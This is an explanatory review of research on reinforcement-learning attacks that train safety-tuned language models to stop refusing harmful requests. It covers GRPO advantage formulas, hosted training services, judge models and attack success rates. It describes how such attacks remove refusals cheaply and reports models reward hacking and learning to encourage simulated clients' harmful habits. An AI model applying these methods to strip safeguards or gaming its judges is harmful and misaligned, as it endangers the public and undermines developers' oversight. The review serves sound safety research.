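# Harmful reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of reasoning models

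## What is harmful reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, and who could carry it out?

Harmful reinforcement-learning fine-tuning takes a language model that its developer has trained to refuse dangerous requests and trains it further, rewarding it for complying. The model answers a harmful request several times, a second model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Over many rounds, the model gradually stops refusing. Developers use the same procedure with a different reward to make models better at mathematics or more polite.

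Researchers first examined the idea in 2024. Most of the evidence comes from a few papers published in 2025 and 2026, and most of their experiments used open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training adjusts).

### Safety training and refusals

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token according to those probabilities. Pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, teaches the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This phase does little to make the model respond differently to a request for a phishing email than to a request for a birthday greeting.

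In safety training, which comes afterwards, developers train the model on written examples of following instructions well (instruction tuning) and on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns those judgements into a reward. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the reward and trains directly on the pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a paper on protecting code-writing models, lists these as the main methods of alignment and notes that a small amount of harmful fine-tuning can undo much of their effect.

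The visible product of safety training is the refusal, a reply that declines a request. In *Bait*, Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) asked gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, for help with a software attack and got a one-line apology. Because gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers, it had first produced a good deal of this reasoning, called a chain of thought. There it classified the request as advice that facilitates wrongdoing, recited the policy against such advice and concluded that it must refuse. Safety training can therefore affect both a reasoning model's chain of thought and its final reply, and an attack may change either.

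Harmful reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, as the term is used here, uses reinforcement learning to remove a model's refusals. Whoever does it gets access to what the model has already learned, because refusal training mostly affects what a model is inclined to say and does much less to what it knows. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) distinguishes this anti-refusal training from domain-specific training, which tries to make the model more capable at, say, hacking. The paper also describes how OpenAI handled knowledge and refusals separately when it built the gpt-oss models, by filtering hazardous biological material out of the pretraining data and training the models to refuse.

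### Copying answers, and scoring the model's own

Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. In supervised fine-tuning the data consist of requests with written answers, and training raises the probability that the model gives those answers. The quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$$

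where $x$ is a request, $y$ the written answer, $D$ the dataset and $\theta$ the parameters. The symbol $\pi_\theta$ stands for the policy, which is the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

Reinforcement learning has no written answer to copy. The quantity to maximise is the average reward,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\sum_{y} r(x,y)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]$$

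where $r$ is a reward, a number that says how good a response is, and the sum runs over every response $y$ that the policy might give, each weighted by its probability. The important change is in where $y$ comes from. In the supervised formula somebody put it in the dataset; in this one the policy produced it.

*TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) divides a round of such training into four steps. First, the policy produces several responses to a request, called rollouts. A separate model, the judge, then scores each rollout, and this score is the rollout's reward. The algorithm turns the reward into an advantage, which measures how much better the rollout scored than its comparison group. Finally, the algorithm updates the parameters so that rollouts with a high advantage become more likely and the others less likely. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which most of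 the attack papers use, the comparison group is the set of rollouts for the same request. Training of this sort is on-policy, meaning that the policy learns from responses it has just produced.

The method therefore works only if the model already sometimes does what the trainer wants. OpenAI's customer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* warns that a model with a 0% success rate at a task cannot improve this way, because no sampled answer scores higher than the others.

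Either method becomes an attack when someone uses it to make a model comply with harmful requests. In a supervised attack, the attacker trains a safety-trained model on written examples of harmful requests paired with compliant answers. In an RL attack, the attacker uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with such requests.

The two attacks require different materials. For a supervised attack, somebody must write the harmful answers or extract them from a model that has no safeguards. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *HarmRLVR*, extracted them to build a supervised attack for comparison with their RL attack, which used 64 harmful requests and no answers. Feng and colleagues likewise gave both attacks the same requests and left the answers out of the RL version. An RL attacker does need a judge, but recognising a harmful answer is much easier than writing one, and many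 moderation models are built to do it. Feng and colleagues' RL attacks also took little longer than their supervised ones, at 40 to 55 minutes compared with 30 to 55 on the same pair of data-centre GPUs.

Judges also measure the outcome of an attack. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully, according to a judge. It depends heavily on the judge and on the test requests. After RL attacks on the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Liu and colleagues report a rate of 97% on one set of test requests, and Feng and colleagues report 45% on another. The attacks also differed, but a gap that wide is a good reason to compare rates within a paper and rarely across papers.

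### Entropy and KL divergence

Two quantities recur in explanations of why RL attacks work and in attempts to stop them.

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v)$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary and $p(v)$ is its probability. Response entropy is the average of $H$ over all the tokens of a response. Suppose a model can open its reply in only two ways, with "Sorry" or with "Sure". If each has probability 0.5, the entropy is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ (with natural logarithms), the highest value that two outcomes allow. If "Sorry" has probability 0.99, the entropy drops to about 0.06, and at certainty it is zero.

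Reinforcement learning depends on entropy, which governs how much the rollouts vary. A model that opens with "Sorry" 99 times in 100 will usually produce a whole group of refusals, and the judge will score them all about equally, leaving little for the algorithm to reinforce. Feng and colleagues built a defence on this observation.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one model's output distribution has moved from another's. With $P$ for the retrained model and $Q$ for the original,

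$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The original model assigns the same two openings, "Sorry" and "Sure", probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the retrained model assigns each 0.5. The divergence is $0.5\log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\log(0.5/0.1) \approx 0.51$. If retraining had reversed the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence would be about 1.76. For two identical models it is zero. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ in the 50–50 case gives 0.37 instead of 0.51, so the divergence depends on the order of the models and is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

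People who train models often reduce the reward by a multiple of the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model, which keeps the policy close to that model. Researchers who study attacks also use this divergence to measure how much an attack changed the model.

### Open weights and hosted training

An attacker can retrain an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, or use a hosted reinforcement fine-tuning service. Customers of such a service supply prompts and a scoring rule, and the provider runs the training. The attacker therefore has less control over training when using a service than when retraining an open-weight model directly.

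| | Open-weight model | Reinforcement fine-tuning service |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the requests and the reward | Attacker | Attacker |
| Who runs the rollouts and the updates | Attacker | Provider |
| Where the finished model sits | On the attacker's own machines | On the provider's servers |
| When the defender can act | Before release only | Before, during and after training |

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot change the copies people have downloaded. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI models. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. OpenAI reverted to the previous version, which it could do because it served GPT-4o from its own computers. It cannot do this for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading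 more than 3 million times a month. Filters shipped with an open model help little because users can switch them off, and nobody can monitor usage centrally. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so a realistic defence aims to make undoing them sufficiently difficult.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) groups defences by whether they act while the developer is aligning the model, while someone is fine-tuning it, or afterwards as a repair. Defences that act during or after fine-tuning require the defender to control the fine-tuning. For an open-weight model, that leaves only the defences that the developer builds in before release.

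A provider of hosted training has more ways to intervene. Huang and colleagues write that customers of Tinker, Thinking Machines' training service, control the prompts and the score each response gets, while the provider controls the rollouts and the parameter updates. The researchers attacked a model through Tinker as customers, but they had to test their defence on their own testbed because the defence alters the rollouts and updates, which Tinker does not let customers change. The provider also serves the finished model, so it can monitor the model's use or withdraw it.

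None of this stopped the attack on Tinker. Huang and colleagues say such an attack can cost as little as $20. Their attack raised gpt-oss-20b's average harmfulness on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 0.25% to 79.2%, as rated by a judge model. They say they deleted the resulting model.

Feng and colleagues name two other services of this type, from Amazon and OpenAI. OpenAI is phasing out its service, which had opened to verified organisations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1*, and supported one reasoning model, o4-mini. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives a shutdown date of 23 October 2026 for o4-mini. Organisations new to fine-tuning have been unable to start jobs since May 2026, and no customer will be able to start them from 6 January 2027.

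The resources an attacker needs depend on the goal. To estimate the worst that anyone could do with gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues assumed a team with strong reinforcement-learning infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. That budget had to cover the search for new biological and hacking skills as well as the removal of refusals. Removing only the refusals from a smaller model takes far less. Cao (2025), an independent researcher, did it in *Fight Fire with Fire* with four gaming-class graphics cards. Huang and colleagues also consider a customer who intends no harm but whose prompts or reward weaken the model's safety training.

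### From supervised attacks to reinforcement learning

The first harmful fine-tuning attacks were supervised. In autumn 2023, several groups showed that a small amount of fine-tuning could undo safety training. Lermen and colleagues did this to a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, and Qi and colleagues found that the damage could occur "even when users do not intend to" cause it. Liu and colleagues later wrote that a few dozen harmful examples can undo safety alignment that takes about a million examples. Researchers responded to these attacks with a series of defences. According to Feng and colleagues, most of the defences simulate a supervised attack and train the model in the opposite direction.

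In 2024, Rosati and colleagues studied what happens when an attacker uses reinforcement learning instead. They examined RLHF with unsafe feedback, where the preferences meant to teach safe behaviour favour harmful answers. According to Liu and colleagues, this was the first exploration of harmful reinforcement learning, and it showed that training with DPO or Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO, could do more damage than supervised fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues call the experiments preliminary, but conclude from them that existing defences were easy to bypass.

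DPO is an awkward member of that pair because it learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, so the attacker still has to find harmful text and the training is not on-policy. When Liu and colleagues tried it on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the attack success rate was 42%, against 84% for a supervised attack and 97% for GRPO. The DPO-trained model tended to repeat the harmful request instead of answering it. This result comes from one model and one small dataset, but it fits poorly with the earlier finding and suggests that DPO results are a weak guide to on-policy attacks.

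Most of the on-policy work dates from 2025. In May, Cao used GRPO to raise the harmfulness scores of three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from 0–2 to 7–9 on a ten-point scale, and also proposed a defence. In August, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance cut gpt-oss-120b's refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly zero while maintaining its benchmark performance. The model remains the largest in this literature. OpenAI still released it, judging that even the maliciously trained versions mostly fell short of o3, which the company already offered. Feng and colleagues also first circulated their comparison of the two attacks in August. In October, Liu and colleagues reported an average attack success rate of 96% across five models.

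Papers published in 2026 carried out the attack with less data and in new settings. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that one fairly mild prompt, with no answer attached, was enough to unalign all 15 language models it tried, and that a ten-prompt version of the method worked on an image generator. In November, Huang and colleagues reported their attack through Tinker. They also studied agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, by mixing harmful requests into training on ordinary jobs such as online shopping.

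## How does a reward turn refusal into compliance?

An RL attack makes some of the model's own answers more probable and others less. The same few formulas used in ordinary training determine how much each answer's probability changes.

### From a score to a change in the parameters

The average reward $J(\theta)$ depends on the parameters only through the probabilities that the policy assigns to its responses. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

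$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

The left-hand side is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the average reward fastest. The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own responses, which a trainer can estimate from a few rollouts. The judge supplies only a number, so the trainer doesn't need access to the judge's internals.

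Algorithms that follow this estimate are called policy-gradient methods, and the simplest is REINFORCE. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, splits the update into two factors. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ points in the direction that makes a response more likely. The size of the number in front of it determines how far to move, and the number's sign determines whether the response becomes more or less likely.

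Raw rewards serve badly as that number. If a judge scores from 0 to 1, no response ever gets a negative score, and training pushes up whatever the policy happened to sample. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$, such as the average reward. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, point out that this makes the estimate less noisy without biasing it. The reason is short. The probabilities of all responses sum to 1, so

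$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big] = b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Subtracting the baseline $b$ from the reward $r$ gives the simplest form of the advantage, $r-b$. A refusal that scores 0 when the baseline is 0.25 has an advantage of $-0.25$, so the update makes it less likely.

### The GRPO formulas

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in a 2024 paper on mathematics and later used it to train its reasoning model R1. GRPO uses the group's mean reward as the baseline. For $K$ rollouts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_K$,

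$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma+\delta},\qquad \bar r=\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K} r_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}(r_j-\bar r)^2}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $\delta$ a very small constant that prevents division by zero. The algorithm then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big)\right]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

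where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$ and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of its $t$-th token under the policy being updated, divided by the probability under the policy that sampled it.

Subtracting the mean separates the rollouts to reinforce from those to suppress. Dividing by the standard deviation puts every group on the same scale, which gives extra weight to groups whose rewards barely vary. Some researchers regard this as a bias and leave the division out. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the book that contains Lambert's chapter, notes that groups with many failures and a few successes then count for less, although they may hold the most useful signal. In an RL attack on a well-aligned model, nearly every informative group looks like this, with many refusals and one compliant response.

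Every token in a rollout shares the same advantage $A_i$, as Feng and colleagues note, so the word that turned the answer towards compliance gets the same credit as a comma. Over many rollouts, the credit for commas averages out because they occur in refusals too. A reasoning model's chain of thought is part of the rollout, so its tokens also get the credit, even if the judge scored only the final answer.

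Clipping limits how much a single batch of rollouts can change the policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced the technique, which removes the incentive to move $\rho$, the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, outside the interval from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and a token in a well-scored rollout has probability 0.10, the objective stops improving once that probability reaches 0.12. If the rollout scored badly, the objective stops improving once the probability falls to 0.08. A model's behaviour therefore tends to change over many steps. But clipping may do little in practice. When Ahmadian and colleagues trained models on human preferences, it took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it made no meaningful difference.

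The last term is the KL penalty, where $\beta$ sets its size and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the starting model. In ordinary training, this penalty keeps the policy from drifting into incoherent text that happens to score well. In an RL attack, the reference is the safety-trained model, so the penalty also pulls the policy back towards refusing. This pull can be too weak to prevent the attack. Liu and colleagues included a KL term and still reached an attack success rate of 94% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

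### Four answers to one request

Suppose the policy answers a harmful request four times. Three answers are refusals, which the judge scores 0, and one complies and scores 1. The mean score is 0.25, and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives an advantage of about −0.58 for each refusal and +1.73 for the compliant answer. The update therefore makes the compliant answer considerably more likely and each refusal somewhat less likely.

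The exact figures depend on the definition of the standard deviation. Dividing by $K-1$ instead of $K$ inside the square root would give $-0.5$ and $+1.5$. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on how to limit policy updates, mentions that the estimate varies with this definition, the size of the group and the diversity of its rewards.

If all four answers are refusals, or all four comply, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The judge's scores then contribute nothing to the update, and only the KL term can still move the policy. Groups with identical rewards are common enough that *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), a paper on training models to write formal proofs, describes collecting only samples with a non-zero advantage and waiting for a full batch before each update.

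GRPO scales rewards by their spread within the group, so rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 0.1 produce the same advantages as 0, 0, 0 and 1. The best answer is reinforced just as strongly when it is barely better than the rest. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) criticize GRPO for this in *REINFORCE++*, writing that the advantage explodes when the rewards are nearly equal. That slightly overstates the problem, since an advantage computed this way cannot exceed $\sqrt{K-1}$ for a group of $K$ answers, or 1.73 for a group of four. But a difference of 0.01, which may be only noise in the judge's scores, can still count as much as the difference between a refusal and full compliance.

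An attack can therefore start making progress while the model is still refusing. Cao shows how one model's answers to a request for help with cracking WiFi passwords changed during training. At step 1 it refused, scoring 0 out of 10. At step 10 it still opened with a refusal but then offered some tips, such as asking the network provider, and scored 2. By step 20 it was recommending cracking tools and scored 9. The algorithm reinforces a refusal with tips when the other answers in the group are flat refusals, because it is the best of them, even though it is hardly a success for the attacker.

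### Why the model must already comply sometimes

If the policy complies with a request with probability $p$, a group of $K$ independent rollouts contains at least one compliant answer with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. To give a signal the group must also contain at least one refusal. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, give the probability of such a mixed group as

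$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1-p^K-(1-p)^K$$

The table shows this for groups of four. The last column is for a hypothetical model that can only comply (reward 1) or refuse (reward 0). For this model, the average push that a group gives to the log-odds of complying, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, equals the average standard deviation of the group's rewards.

| Probability of complying | At least one compliant answer in four | Mixed group | Average push towards complying |
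|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.0002 |
| 0.01 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 0.02 |
| 0.08 | 28% | 28% | 0.12 |
| 0.30 | 76% | 75% | 0.34 |
| 0.50 | 94% | 88% | 0.40 |
| 0.92 | almost 100% | 28% | 0.12 |

The model learns from only about one group in 2,500 when the probability is 0.0001, but from more than a quarter of groups when it is 0.08. Feng and colleagues prove a related bound that ties the size of the update to the policy's entropy.

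The table also shows a feedback loop, which Cao describes as self-reinforcing. Each reinforced compliance raises $p$, which makes the next mixed group more likely, and that group raises $p$ again. The increase is largest when the model complies half the time and shrinks as refusals become rare, so compliance should rise slowly, then quickly, then level off. Cao's WiFi example fits this pattern, with scores of 0, 2, 9 and 9 at steps 1, 10, 20 and 50, though it covers only one request.

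The same parameters produce all of a real model's answers, so its answers to different requests are not independent, although the table treats them as if they were. Compliance learned on a request that the model seldom refuses can carry over to one that it nearly always refuses. The average refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will resist the attack. Feng and colleagues observed this while attacking a model that they had trained to answer harmful requests with as little variation as possible. In the first ten steps, most rollouts fell into the same low-scoring region, but a small fraction had positive rewards, and the attack amplified those.

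Sampling more rollouts per request also raises the chance of a mixed group. When Liu and colleagues did this, their attack worked much better on Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with strong safety training, but barely changed on a Llama model that complied easily, as the formula predicts. Safety training that lowers $p$ forces an attacker to sample more, but as long as $p$ is above zero, enough sampling will produce a response to reward.

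Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, call this effect a safety buffer. They used GRPO to train 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, with a judge that simulated users' satisfaction. In one environment, the model acted as a life coach, and half of its simulated clients wanted encouragement for a harmful habit such as drinking. Larger chat models mostly learned to please these clients without encouraging the habit. Two pretrained 7-billion-parameter models without instruction or safety training encouraged it about as much as the smallest chat models did. They credit safety training with the difference, although the comparison cannot separate its effect from that of instruction tuning.

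Larger models were not always more resistant. In two other environments, one with general advice and one with political questions, larger chat models exploited the simulated users more than smaller ones did. Behaviour before training also did not predict which models would resist. In the life-coach environment, the Qwen1.5 models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with no measurable tendency to exploit the vulnerable clients. The 4-billion-parameter model showed no such tendency for the first half of training, but then changed sharply and ended up more exploitative than the two models smaller than it. This was a milder test than an RL attack because the judge rewarded satisfaction, so a model could score well without doing harm.

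The need for mixed groups also makes it harder to use GRPO to make models safer. Chen and colleagues rewarded Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models for safe answers to harmful requests, and found that half of the groups of eight responses were entirely unsafe, so those groups contained no safe answer to learn from. Ordinary GRPO raised Qwen3-4B's average safety error slightly, from 22.6% to 24.9%, but cut that of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 39.1% to 16.1%. The average covers three sets of harmful requests and a test of needless refusals. To address this problem, they added written examples of safe answers, which the model can learn from even when none of its own rollouts is safe.

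### Other algorithms, same dependence

PPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++ differ from GRPO mainly in what they compare a rollout with. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict from any point in a response how much reward is still to come. Its advantage at token $t$ is

$$A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the request plus the text written so far, $V$ is the critic's prediction, and $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that reduce the weight of later steps. With both set to 1, the sum comes to the reward from that point on minus what the critic predicted. PPO can thus give each token its own advantage, but the critic is often as large as the policy and takes up a great deal of memory.

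RLOO, short for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, has no critic. It scores each response by its reward minus the average reward of the other responses to the same request, and does not divide by the standard deviation. REINFORCE++ compares each response with the whole training batch, which covers many requests, and its basic form samples only one response per request.

| Algorithm | What it compares a rollout with | Advantages for rewards 0, 0, 0, 1 |
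|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Group mean, scaled by the group's standard deviation | −0.58 three times, +1.73 |
| RLOO | Mean of the other three rollouts | −0.33 three times, +1 |
| PPO | The critic's prediction | −0.25 three times, +0.75, if the critic predicts 0.25 throughout |
| REINFORCE++ | Mean and standard deviation of the batch | −0.10 three times, +9.95, if 96 other responses in the batch all score 0 |

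The last row leaves out the KL penalty, which REINFORCE++ subtracts from the reward. When rewards are compared across a whole batch, as in that row, a rare success can have a very large advantage. One compliant answer to an easy request also gives a slightly negative advantage to refusals of all the other requests in the batch.

In all four cases a constant added to every reward makes no difference, at least once PPO's critic has learned to expect it. For the two methods that use a group mean, this follows from an identity. Leaving out the scaling,

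$$\sum_{i}(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)=\frac1K\sum_{i<j}(r_i-r_j)\,\nabla_\theta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)}$$

Rewards appear on the right-hand side only as differences between pairs. Each pair moves probability from the lower-reward response to the higher-reward one, and has no effect if the rewards are equal. REINFORCE++ gets a signal from the rewards only if they differ somewhere in the batch, and PPO only if a reward differs from the critic's prediction. A new critic may predict badly and produce nonzero advantages even when every answer is a refusal, but these come from its errors and shrink as it learns.

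Feng and colleagues attacked three models with all four algorithms, and every combination worked. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, the share of harmful answers to one set of requests rose from 6% to between 70% and 80%. The choice of algorithm therefore seems to matter little. Ahmadian and colleagues found similar evidence in ordinary training, where plain REINFORCE beat PPO at training models on human preferences. They attribute this to the fact that a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible continuations, so it can do without much of PPO's machinery for stabilising training. Cao argues that a defence should target the differences in reward, since every such algorithm needs them.

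### The judge decides what the model learns

The update uses scores, with no representation of what the trainer wanted, and moves the policy towards whatever raises those scores. When that differs from what the trainer intended, researchers call it reward hacking.

If a judge only checks that an answer contains no refusal, an empty answer passes. A judge that sees the answer but not the request may score alarming text on some other subject as highly as real help. Liu and colleagues therefore gave their judge both the request and the answer. Even with both, a judge that cannot distinguish a procedure that works from one that only sounds plausible gives them the same score, so training does not favor the one that works.

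Eshuijs and colleagues used a regression to measure how much their judge's reward depended on the harmfulness of each answer and how much on features of its language. In the political environment, harmfulness explained most of the reward. In the two advice environments, language features accounted for a sizeable part of what the regression could explain. Asking the user a question raised the reward there, while cautionary phrases and plain refusals lowered it. A model could therefore get a higher reward by asking questions, without changing how harmful its advice was.

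Hu and colleagues suspect that GRPO is particularly prone to reward hacking. When they trained on human preferences, GRPO's reward rose quickly, but so did its KL divergence from the starting model, while REINFORCE++ improved more steadily and diverged less. The evidence is indirect, because the two methods scored almost the same on a separate benchmark (46.8 and 46.7).

Reward hacking has not prevented the published RL attacks from working. When Liu and colleagues replaced their judge with a different model, the attack success rate on the Llama model fell only from 97% to 94%. A general-purpose model is apparently a good enough judge, at least when the aim is compliance and nobody checks whether the answers are correct.

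Answers that sound dangerous but help little can distort measurements of harmfulness. Feng and colleagues evaluated attacked models with two judges, a classifier that labels answers safe or unsafe and a larger model that rates how harmful they are. In one test, they added an older defence to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and then attacked it with REINFORCE++. The classifier flagged 65% of its answers to HarmBench requests as unsafe, compared with 47% for the same model without the defence, but the larger model's average rating was lower, at 6.9 compared with 9.0. Answers that sound dangerous but help little would produce this pattern, as would a defence that had damaged the model's ability to answer anything well.

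Evaluating with a different judge from the one used in training is a partial safeguard, because a model can't then score well just by exploiting the training judge's quirks. Eshuijs and colleagues did this and also rated 150 answers themselves without seeing the judge's scores. The evaluation judge agreed with the researchers nearly as well as they agreed with one another, but it rated answers in the two advice environments as less harmful than they did.

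## How completely does it remove safety, in chat models and in reasoning models?

RL attacks made every model in the four main studies much more harmful, and many of the models almost stopped refusing. It is less certain how useful their answers became, or how much more damage an RL attack does than a supervised one. Both estimates depend heavily on how researchers measure harm.

### How researchers measure harm

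Cao tested the attacked models on 20 new requests for each of two kinds of harm, biochemical hazards and cybercrime. The other three studies mostly used published test sets. *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested Microsoft's attack on five such sets, with three judges.

| Test set | Requests | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 | Feng and colleagues: the classifier BeaverDam-7B, and a 0–10 rating by Llama-3.1-70B. Russinovich and colleagues, on a validation set of 100: the classifier LlamaGuard-3 |
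| StrongREJECT | 313 | Feng and colleagues: the same two. Russinovich and colleagues: the test set's own evaluator, which grades from 0 to 1 |
| Sorry-Bench | 450, in 45 categories | Russinovich and colleagues: a Mistral model fine-tuned for the purpose |
| AdvBench | 520 | Liu and colleagues: a 1–5 rating by GPT-4o-mini. Russinovich and colleagues: LlamaGuard-3 |
| HEx-PHI | 300 | Liu and colleagues: the same 1–5 rating |
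| JailbreakBench | 100 | Russinovich and colleagues: LlamaGuard-3 |

These judges apply different standards. Liu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the answer gets the top score of 5, for fulfilling the harmful request completely. An answer that contains prohibited material but doesn't fully comply gets a 4 and counts as a failure. BeaverDam-7B only classifies answers as safe or unsafe under a fixed set of moderation rules. The Llama rating comes closer to measuring practical help. It is zero for refusals, incoherent text and solutions that could only work in fiction, and otherwise rises with how much the answer would help.

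The last two measures give different results even for models that nobody has attacked. When Feng and colleagues tested the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on HarmBench, the classifier flagged 8% of its answers as unsafe, but the average rating was 4.2 out of 10. Since no answer can score more than 10, at least 42% of them must have scored above zero, which means the rater found some help in at least five times as many answers as the classifier flagged.

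Two of the groups compared their judges with human raters. Liu and colleagues had people rate 50 answers. GPT-4o-mini gave the same score on 43 and came within one point on 48. People agreed with nine of its ten top scores, which is a good result, but ten answers are a small sample for validating a success rate that counts only top scores. Feng and colleagues labelled 480 answers by hand. BeaverDam-7B matched those labels best when given only the answer, while LlamaGuard-3 flagged many safe answers as harmful.

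LlamaGuard-3 judged three of Microsoft's five test sets, and its results there give another reason to distrust it. Russinovich and colleagues included a version of Ministral 3 14B Instruct whose weights had been edited in an attempt to remove its safety training. The edit wrecked the model, cutting its score on a set of grade-school maths problems from 85% to 1.7%. LlamaGuard-3 still counted 90% of the model's answers to AdvBench as successful attacks. The evaluators for Sorry-Bench and StrongREJECT put the attack success rate at 0% and 1%, so they are the more trustworthy measures in that study.

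Percentages from different papers are not comparable, even for the same model and test set. After RL attacks on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Feng and colleagues report 45% on HarmBench, while Russinovich and colleagues report 83%. On StrongREJECT, Feng and colleagues report the higher figure, 79% compared with 70%. The two groups trained the model differently, but if one attack were stronger, it should have scored higher on both test sets.

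### Results on chat models

Cao wrote that harm scores rose from 0–2 to 7–9 in only 50 training steps, but Cao's table supports this for only two of the three models. At step 50, Llama 3 8B scored 8.9 and Ministral-8B scored 8.4, but Qwen2.5-7B scored 2.5. Qwen2.5-7B reached 4.8 at step 100 and 7.9 at step 200.

The scores also came from the criteria used as the attack's reward, so they cannot reveal reward hacking. One printed answer suggests that this was a real problem. After 185 steps, a model answered a request about a toxic gas by repeating phrases about unstable and poisonous substances, with no usable instructions. Cao presents this answer as an example of increasingly detailed and technical harmful content. Cao's experiments show that refusals collapse, but they are weaker evidence of how dangerous the answers are. They also include no supervised attack for comparison.

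Liu and colleagues did make that comparison, in a paper published at the ACL computational linguistics conference in July 2026. The table gives the attack success rates they reported, averaged over AdvBench and HEx-PHI.

| Model | Before | Supervised attack | RL attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2% | 84% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 87% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 80% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 29% | 84% | 96% |
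| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 5% | 90% | 94% |
| Average | 9% | 85% | 96% |

The RL attack did better than the supervised attack on every model, by 4 to 15 percentage points. To make the supervised attack a strong competitor, Liu and colleagues tuned it on Llama-3-8B and, for both attacks, reported the point in training at which the model was most harmful. They picked that point with the same evaluation that produced the final figures, which makes both attacks look somewhat better than they would on fresh requests.

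The size of the RL attack's lead over the supervised attack depends a good deal on counting only scores of 5. The average score on the 1–5 scale rose from 1.65 to 4.81 after the supervised attack and to 4.94 after the RL attack, so the supervised attack's increase was 96% as large.

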